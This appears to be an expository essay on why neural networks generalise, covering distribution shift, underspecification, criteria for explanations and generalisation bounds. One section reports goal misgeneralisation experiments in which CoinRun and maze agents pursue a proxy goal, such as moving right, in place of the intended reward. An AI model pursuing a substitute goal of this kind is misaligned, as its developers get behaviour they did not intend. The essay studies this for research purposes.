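# Theories of generalisation in neural networks and the explanation of behaviour in new settings

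## Generalisation, distribution shift and underspecification

Generalisation is how a trained model performs on inputs that were absent from its training data. A spam filter has to judge emails written after it was trained, and a language model has to answer questions that appear nowhere in its training text. For new inputs that resemble the training data, statistics offers a fairly mature account of when a model will do well. But Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that existing theory barely covers inputs that differ from the training data and offers no guarantees for them in the general case.

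### Training and testing

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. The output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest setting, each training example pairs an input x with a correct output y, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from y. Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how the average loss would change if that weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the average loss on the training examples, ∇L is its slope and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times, usually with a small random batch of examples each time. A number called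 the random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so it also influences the final weights.

Developers want a low expected loss over the training distribution, the probability distribution that the examples are assumed to come from. They can't compute this from a finite sample, so they minimise the average loss on the sample instead. Ilievski and colleagues explain that the training error underestimates the expected error because training has adjusted the weights to those examples. Developers therefore hold back a separate test set. Error on the test set is an unbiased estimate of expected error on the training distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between that expected error and the training error. A network that makes no mistakes in training and gets 30% of a large test set wrong has a gap of roughly 30 percentage points. Theorems called generalisation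 bounds put an upper limit on the gap.

All of this assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Sometimes the examples aren't independent. Ilievski and colleagues cite Li and Flanigan's finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the older test questions had leaked into its training data. More often, the distributions differ because people use the model on data unlike the data it was trained on.

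### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a change between training and use, either in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct outputs. Three kinds have standard names.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct output for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The brightness and contrast are different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

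In label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the inputs within each class are distributed as before. For example, a model that diagnoses flu from symptoms might be trained on winter patients and used on summer patients. Suppose a certain set of symptoms occurs in 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it. If 30% of patients have flu in winter, a patient with those symptoms has a 77% chance of having it. If only 2% have flu in summer, the chance is 14%. A model that still reports 77% in summer will raise many false alarms.

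In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct outputs change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting articles into local and world news, where the right answer depends on where the newspaper is based.

Under covariate shift, a network that had learned the true relation between x and y would still predict correctly, so good generalisation is possible. Under concept shift, even a network that fits the training distribution perfectly gives wrong answers, and the old data alone can't correct them.

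### What counts as novel

The definitions above compare two known distributions. This was reasonable when a training set was a collection of photographs in a fixed list of categories, but it is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data as ill-defined for such models, because the categories in web data are open-ended and blend into one another.

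Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, add two practical complications. Developers often do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check an input against it. Training also comes in stages. After a first stage on general data, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. A coding request in an unusual format may be familiar from the first stage but new relative to the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues argue that if the model then fails, it has failed at following instructions, which requires a different remedy from missing knowledge.

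Even when the data is available, "novel" could mean several things. It could mean that the input is rare, with a very low probability under the training distribution. This definition requires a threshold, and for language models researchers commonly use the probability that the model itself assigns to a text instead. To get round this problem, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small character-level model from scratch on stories generated by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typing errors, so a misspelt word was almost guaranteed to be new to the model.

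It could also mean outside the range of the data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define this range as the convex hull of the training points, which in two dimensions is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For d = 100 that is about 11 trillion, and a typical image has many thousands of dimensions. Using a network's internal representation instead of raw pixels does not help much. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, 90% of test images fell inside the hull when the researchers kept 10 of the representation's 512 dimensions, but only 1% did when they kept 30. Networks still classify these images well,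 so lying outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure.

Or the input could combine familiar parts in a new way. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) formally defines this case as one where every component occurred somewhere in training, but never in this combination. A blue triangle would qualify if the training images included only blue squares and red triangles. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) makes the same distinction with strings of letters. For a model trained on APPL, the string PALP rearranges familiar letters, while APPY contains a letter absent from the training inputs. Whether an input counts as a new combination depends on what one takes the parts to be. If the parts are words, nearly every long sentence is a new combination, and most of these sentences cause no trouble.

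A model can seem to generalise better than it does if researchers mistake familiar kinds of input for new ones. CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, performed well on sketches and paintings, and many researchers took this as evidence that it could handle unfamiliar styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a model of the same type on 57 million web images, filtered to keep only natural photographs. Its accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar images was 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on a random web sample of the same size, which contained an estimated 8% to 14% of such images. The two models had similar accuracy on ordinary photographs (39.7% and 37.0%). Much of the apparent generalisation to new styles therefore came from training on images in those styles. The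 relative drop in accuracy was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger datasets, though they did not test any.

### Underspecification

Even when everyone agrees that an input is new, the training data may not determine what the network will do with it. Underspecification means that several solutions fit the training distribution equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

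Suppose the training points are x = 0, 1 and 2, with y = x. The function f(x) = x fits them exactly. So does g(x) = x + x(x−1)(x−2), because the added product is zero at all three points. At x = 5 the product is 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, so f gives 5 and g gives 65. Multiplying the product by any constant still gives a perfect fit, so the three points are compatible with any value at x = 5.

Testing on more examples from the training distribution does not help distinguish f from g. If that distribution contains only the inputs 0, 1 and 2, a test set of a million examples just repeats those three inputs, and both functions get every one right. Training error, test error and generalisation gap are therefore zero for both. Testing at x = 3 would separate them, since f gives 3 and g gives 9, but that input lies outside the training distribution.

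Inductive bias decides between f and g. It is whatever in the architecture and the training procedure favours one fitting solution over another. A procedure that can fit only straight lines returns f. A procedure that can fit any cubic curve, and adjusts its four coefficients from zero by gradient descent on the squared error, returns the perfect fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Here that is h(x) = (5x + 3x² − x³)/7, which is neither f nor g.

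| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| g(x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 65 |
| h(x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | −3.6 |

The result also depends on the starting point. If the coefficient of x² starts at −1 instead of 0, the same procedure ends at a curve that gives about 9.3 at x = 5, and nothing in the data favours this value over −3.6. A bias towards functions like f, which are simple by some stated measure, is called simplicity bias. Whether real networks have one is a question about training rather than the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, includes the preference imposed by the training algorithm among the questions that organise the field.

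### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The best-known evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The paper begins with a textbook epidemic model that has two unknown parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. Yet the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. In simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of fits whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the starting value of D determined which fit the procedure returned.

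They then looked for the same effect in working neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the original spread. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on these images. The spread grew less on other stress tests. The standard deviation was 0.3 points for changes in brightness and about twice the ordinary figure for photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

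The spread across seeds matters more here than the fall in accuracy. Some models fail because the wrong feature predicts the label in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so one would expect every copy of such a model to learn the same defect. But when copies that differ only in their seed fail in different ways, the training data have not fully determined what the model learns.

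The other case studies vary in strength. The performance of ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for a classifier of skin conditions, because only one skin type showed variation that clearly exceeded sampling noise, and the researchers call that result exploratory. They also produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, from five initial training runs and twenty fine-tuning runs on each. The versions all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a sentence-similarity test, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

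These models are small by present standards, and size may make a difference. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in their seed. Late in training, larger models came back into agreement faster, while smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, as one would expect if training constrains the solution least where data are sparse. Their measure of disagreement is an average over words, so it could stay low even if two models disagreed sharply in some unusual situation. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) still treats variation between seeds as large enough that researchers need more evidence before claiming that one model beats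 another.

### Looking inside the network

Reading the formulas for f and g is enough to work out their values at x = 5, without further test data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about neural networks. It holds that models with equal loss generalise differently because they contain different internal algorithms and representations, so researchers have to study those as well as performance.

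Researchers cannot read a network's weights as they would a formula, so they rely on indirect tools. They usually describe a network's internals in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. The network often represents it as a direction in its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read such a property from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers use ablation, in which they remove or neutralise a part of the network and see which behaviour changes.

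## What a theory of behaviour in new settings would have to explain

Someone who wants to explain a network's behaviour on new inputs may be asking why training produced this function and not another that fits the data equally well, what function the network now computes, or only what it will do on a particular new input. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a chain in which structure in the training data shapes a network's internal structure, which then determines how the network generalises. These three questions concern different parts of that chain.

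### Three separate questions

The curve-fitting example shows that a person can know one of these answers without knowing the others. Someone who knew how gradient descent selects among perfect fits, but had never seen the training points, could not write down the curve h or work out its value at x = 5.

Someone who had only the formula for h could calculate its value at x = 5, but could not tell what the same procedure would return from a different starting point or with an extra training point at x = 3. Someone who could only enter inputs and read the outputs would learn the value at x = 5, but not the formula or where it came from.

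Anyone who knows a one-line formula can work out its output for every input, but neural networks are harder to predict. Developers have the weights, so in one sense they know the function, and they can find its output for any input by running it. But running the network only helps with inputs they already have, and developers often need to know about a whole class of inputs before any of them arrive. For that they need a description short enough to reason with, which they lack. Any short description leaves something out, so it may match the network on every input that researchers checked and fail on others.

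Even an exact description of the network may not be enough to explain what a finished product does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is about explaining a network's behaviour by the causes inside it, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish a model from the system around it. A language model only outputs probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Other software picks one, and may also run tools or combine several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect explanations of the model alone to be insufficient when this software is complex.

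### Tests for a good explanation

A good explanation should let researchers predict results before they observe them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to list explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They define accuracy as P(x_T | E), the probability an explanation E gives to the data x_T researchers fitted it to. Fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability it gives to data x_I that were unavailable when they fitted it. Accuracy corresponds to a network's training performance and fruitfulness to its test performance, and the new data may come from a different distribution.

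An explanation can be accurate merely because it is adjustable. For example, the claim that a network computes x + c·x(x−1)(x−2) for some constant c fits the training points 0, 1 and 2 whatever c is, and anyone who has seen the output at x = 5 can choose c to match it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are hard to vary. They score an explanation E by log P(x_T | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. The claim above fails this test because deleting the extra term makes it simpler without changing its accuracy on the training points. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour in deep learning, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing the result.

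An explanation should also come with limits. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compare these to engineering tolerances, which specify the conditions under which an instrument may fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a data distribution, so their definition already limits what an explanation covers. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations on inputs from that distribution. If researchers check an explanation of a vision model only on daytime photographs, they have not shown that it holds for photographs taken at night.

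Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in medicine and social policy. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel asks when a causal finding from one population, such as laboratory rats, carries over to another, such as people. He calls one obstacle the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good guide, researchers must know that people respond in the same way, but if they knew how people respond, they would not need the rats. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi argues that some recent econometric methods face this problem because they require so much knowledge of the target population that researchers could work out the effect from that knowledge alone.

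Steel's proposed solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in rats step by step, then compare rats with people only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. Suppose a chemical harms rats only after a liver enzyme converts it into something else. Researchers can test whether human liver cells make the same conversion without giving anyone the chemical. Rats and people may differ in many other ways, as long as those differences do not affect the result.

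In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott suggests that many problems in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation. For a network, the equivalent of process tracing would be to find the mechanism on familiar inputs and then check whether new inputs still trigger the steps it depends on. But researchers would have to know which steps to check, and a photograph taken at night might activate a part of the network that was inactive for daytime photographs. Biologists can draw on a long record of how species differ, whereas deep learning theory, as Nguyen points out, often can't specify in advance when networks will generalise.

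Third, a theory would have to explain how behaviour would have changed if the training data had been different. This matters in practice because, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, most current methods for making language models behave as intended work by changing what the models are trained on. A developer cannot predict the effect of such a change from a description of one finished network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find this gap in research on circuits, which are groups of network components that together carry out a task. Researchers have described individual circuits but often lack general laws about which circuits a network is likely to contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi question whether cataloguing a network's features is much different from naming beetles without learning how they evolved.

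Finally, the explanation has to be as fine-grained as the question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one request in 100,000. The claim that it never does so is correct for 99.999% of requests, which is close enough for estimating the average error rate. But over ten million requests the model would do the dangerous thing about 100 times, and someone relying on the claim would not expect any of them.

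### Prediction without explanation, and explanation without prediction

Scaling laws, which are formulas relating a network's final loss to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power, are an example of prediction without explanation. Nguyen notes that they have held across many orders of magnitude, so developers can forecast the loss of a large training run before paying for it. The fitted formula does not explain why the loss falls at that rate, or predict what the network will do on any one input. Learning mechanics, a proposed physics-like theory of training, is also meant to predict aggregate quantities such as loss, but from principles.

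Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to the pronouncements of an oracle. People can trust an oracle only for reasons external to the prediction itself, such as its record of being right. This is a serious weakness in new settings because the record comes from familiar settings.

Nguyen observes that biologists understand natural selection even though living systems remain hard to predict and control. For example, they can explain why bacteria exposed to an antibiotic tend to become resistant, but usually can't say which mutation will appear first in a given flask. Similarly, a theory of training might correctly explain why networks generalise at all and still be of little help in predicting what a particular network will do in a new setting.

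### Marr's three levels

Some disagreements about what a network is doing are about the level at which to describe it. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that suits its task. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

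At the computational level, a device that doubles whole numbers turns x into 2x. Its algorithm might add x to itself, or write x in binary and move every digit one place to the left. At the implementation level, it consists of transistors and voltages. Two devices with these different algorithms would behave identically on every input, so a difference in algorithm need not change behaviour. A difference at the computational level must change it for some input, though the change may stay hidden for a long time, as it could with f and g.

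Neural networks are best understood at the lowest level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers formally know essentially everything about the implementation, which is matrix multiplications running on computer chips. They compare these researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom but might still struggle to forecast the weather.

Behaviour on new inputs depends on which function the network computes, which is what Marr's computational level describes. Ordinary test data may not reveal that function, so the algorithm may be the best available evidence of it. Li and colleagues take roughly this approach when they look inside networks for signs of which of two rules the networks follow. But all of Marr's levels describe the trained network, so even a complete account at every level would not explain why training produced it.

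### Does the mechanism have to be real?

An explanation that refers to a "French detector" inside a language model may predict the model's behaviour well. Philosophers of science disagree about whether that is enough to make it a good explanation. Realists hold that the things named in a good theory must also exist, while instrumentalists require only that the theory predict what people observe.

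Ayonrinde and Jaburi side with the realists, at least for mechanistic interpretability, where they require explanations to refer to real entities in the model. They adapt three criteria from earlier work for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property. A probe must be able to read the property from the activations. Removing that information must make the model worse at its task. It must also be possible to make the activations misrepresent the input. For instance, copying the relevant activations from a French sentence into the processing of an English one should make the model more likely to treat the English sentence as French.

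Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. They found that certain attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives each part of its input, predicted its behaviour on new inputs even when the patterns did not produce that behaviour. They point out that geneticists have learned useful things from correlations, such as one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers, and that interventions can mislead too. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. Researchers may then unintentionally select cells with defective p53, which distorts studies of cancer. Removing part of a network could have similar side effects.

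The choice between realism and instrumentalism matters when explanations conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which looked valid. A realist has to conclude that at least one is wrong. An instrumentalist can use either while they make the same predictions, but if their predictions differ on a new kind of input, past success gives no reason to prefer one.

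Instrumentalism is therefore better at providing predictions than at establishing their limits. Researchers who know what produces a behaviour have some idea of what would stop it, but those who know only that two things have been correlated need some other reason to expect the correlation to continue. Li and colleagues look for that reason by training hundreds of models and checking how often the correlation holds. Their results are good evidence about further models trained in the same way, but weaker evidence about models trained differently.

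### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

We can try these tests on a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to study how well game-playing networks generalise. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that lead to reward. The character in CoinRun starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

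Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, each with a coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. In training, collecting the coin had always coincided with reaching the right-hand end, which left the agent's goal underspecified.

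Langosco and colleagues make "acts as if" precise by comparing two ways of predicting an agent's path. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other that it follows a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the assumption of a goal predicts the path better. They tested this definition on artificial paths through a small grid. A path that led to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and one that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.07. The definition is instrumentalist, since it does not require the network to represent a goal internally. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

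Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. But the coin is often on the agent's path, and a policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles plausibly accounts for the remaining 3.6 percentage points, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. The coin may still have had some influence, because in Langosco and colleagues' comparison, agents missed the coin less often than a policy for which it was invisible.

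An explanation also has to be detailed enough to predict more than the score. A clumsy agent that headed for the coin but died on the way in 41% of levels would score the same 59% as a skilful agent that ignored the coin, so someone who correctly forecast the score would still not know which kind of agent to expect.

To describe the function that the network computes, a researcher would have had to work out from ordinary levels alone that the network's movement to the right did not depend on the coin. This would have been difficult with the tools that Langosco and colleagues used. Their training method combines an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates future reward, and they mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they concluded that the coin might still matter somewhat. They got a clearer result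 by comparing 950 images, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere.

When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes the actor's behaviour better than "move to the wall", although the two were indistinguishable in training. Even the critic's estimate would have led to a wrong prediction about the actor, because it was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, which suggests that the agent would stop there.

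Someone explaining the training process would have had to predict the result before there was a network to examine. The result was consistent enough to predict, because agents trained from different random seeds behaved in the same way, whereas D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers differed on pixelated pictures. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal if it is simpler than the intended one or offers more frequent reward. But simplicity could be used to explain either result afterwards. If the agents had chased the coin, one could have said that a distinctive object is simpler to learn than a direction.

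Another of their experiments raises the same problem. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. To predict both results, a theory would need a measure of simplicity, fixed in advance, that counts moving in a direction as simpler than reaching a coin, and colour as simpler than shape. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post prompted by such experiments, asks whether there is an implicit preference for simple goals that would let people guess the outcome.

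The theory would also have to explain how much the training data must change to produce a different result. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, the agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area. More varied training helped in both games, but a developer cannot work out from this how much variety a new task needs.

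Once the two goals had been identified, choosing between them took very little extra information. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method to compare the original training data with recordings from 50 of the altered levels, without reward information. The method produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person picked the coin, and after further training on altered levels the agent collected it 71.70% of the time. Without the human choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates collected it 65.42% of the time. Because the method needs examples from the new setting, it can't predict behaviour there in advance.

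Before any of these experiments, anyone who noticed that the coin was always at the end in training could have warned that good training scores were no evidence about levels where it was somewhere else. They would only have needed to realise that the coin's position might matter, which they could have done without looking inside the network or knowing anything about its inductive bias.

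## Statistical guarantees and where they stop

Training scores could not show what the CoinRun agents would do when the coin moved. It is much easier to predict how a model will perform on new inputs like those it saw in training, and generalisation bounds limit how wrong such a prediction can be. Some bounds now give useful figures for large neural networks, but almost all assume that the new inputs come from the training distribution.

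### How a bound works

Suppose that someone chooses a model before looking at any data. The model is either right or wrong on each example, so its error rate on n independent examples behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error exceeds this observed rate by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. For that many examples, the probability that the true error is more than 0.55 percentage points above the observed rate is at most about 5%.

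This reasoning fails for a network trained on those same examples, because with enough candidate networks, some will fit the examples by luck. A guarantee for the chosen network therefore has to cover every network that training could have chosen.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out a short proof of such a guarantee. Let δ be the probability of failure that we are willing to accept. Before seeing the data, we fix a code that describes every candidate in bits, and give a candidate with a K-bit description a share of δ equal to δ × 2^(−K). If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. We then choose t for each candidate so that exp(−2nt²), its probability of failure, equals its share. Solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

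generalisation gap ≤ √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

for all the candidates at once, and so for whichever one training picks. The theorem holds for any code that we fix in advance, but a badly chosen code makes the descriptions long and the limit loose.

If n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network with a million 32-bit weights has a description of 32 million bits, and the formula gives a limit of about 14.9, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the description were only 1,000 bits, the limit would be about 0.083, so a training error of 2% would guarantee a true error of at most about 10%. The limit reaches 1 when K is about 144,000 bits, so a model's description must fit into less than about 18 kilobytes to get any guarantee from 50,000 examples.

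### Networks that fit random labels

The older and better-known bounds give a single limit for a whole class of models, such as the functions that one architecture can compute. They rely on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, every model in the class has a training error within some fixed distance of its true error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite, and that lower capacity gives a tighter limit.

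Capacity measures how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary data. The usual measure for two-way classification is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate the three corners of a triangle in every possible way, but they can't do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of adjustable parameters can be a misleading guide to capacity. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite.

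In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether limited capacity could explain why neural networks generalise. They trained a small version of Inception, an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10. It classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network in the same way. It still matched every training label, but it classified only 9.78% of the test images correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The generalisation gap grew from 14 percentage points to 90.

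A full-sized Inception network could also fit random labels on the larger ImageNet dataset, matching 95.2% of more than a million labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples, each consisting of d numbers. For CIFAR-10, this is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than working networks have.

An explanation that refers only to the architecture and the training algorithm applies equally to the runs with true and random labels, so any limit that follows from it must allow for a gap of 90 points. This rules out the VC dimension of everything the network could learn, and also Rademacher complexity, which directly measures how well a class fits random labels. It also rules out uniform stability, a limit on how much replacing one training example can affect the result, because this is a property of the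 algorithm that doesn't depend on the labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the experiment also counts against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express, since gradient descent did reach networks that fit arbitrary labels.

Another common explanation was regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage complicated solutions, for instance by keeping weights small. Regularisation helps, but networks can generalise without it. When Zhang and colleagues switched off all such techniques on ImageNet with the true labels, test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Networks can also memorise when regularisation is used. With two of the techniques switched on, the network still matched 91.18% of the random labels.

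None of this rules out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular network that training produced.

### Where uniform convergence fails

Many theorists responded by narrowing the class of networks, deriving error bounds from properties of trained networks such as how far the weights had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, while two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the error to about 30% of its original value and make the bounds more than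 six times as large. Bounds that grow as the error falls can't explain why it falls, although they behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of class could make the approach work, and constructed cases in which no choice can. In one of them, the inputs are points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.1. The task is to tell which sphere a point is on. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on between about 4,000 and 65,000 points, learned this well, and its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points.

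The moved points are correctly labelled and evenly spread over the spheres, so they are as likely to be drawn as any other sample. Uniform convergence allows exceptions for a small share δ of datasets, but the exceptions must be the same for every network in the class. Here each network has its own bad dataset, and together these make up more than δ of all datasets. The bound therefore has to cover at least one good network with its bad dataset, so it must be close to 1. This remains true even if the class contains only the networks that gradient descent produces on this task, all of which have low test error.

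Nagarajan and Kolter proved the corresponding result for a simple linear classifier. For the network on the spheres, they relied on observing that it misclassified the moved points. In both cases they ruled out uniform convergence as the explanation for models trained without explicit regularisation, however narrow the class. They accepted that it might still work with regularisation, and they did not claim that it fails for every network. Their examples do not contradict the classical theorem that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that, under this theorem, uniform convergence can still fail to explain how one particular algorithm generalises on one distribution.

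The argument also covers bounds that give each model its own limit, so the description-length bound would be useless for these networks too. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that gradient descent finds functions that are simple at a large scale but have tiny fluctuations around the training points. These fluctuations rarely affect new inputs, but they take many bits to describe. If so, a developer might get a useful bound by removing them.

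### Bounds for networks that compress well

Researchers have obtained useful bounds in roughly this way by restricting training to a limited number of combinations of the weights, or storing the weights less precisely, so that the trained network has a short description. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who showed with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The formula above gives the same bound for a model with no training errors and a description of about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes.

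Many of these results use PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. The developer fixes one distribution, P, before training and chooses another, Q, afterwards. The bound limits the average error of models drawn from Q, and it replaces K ln 2 with a measure of how much Q differs from P. This can save bits when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, because Q can cover all of them without specifying any one exactly.

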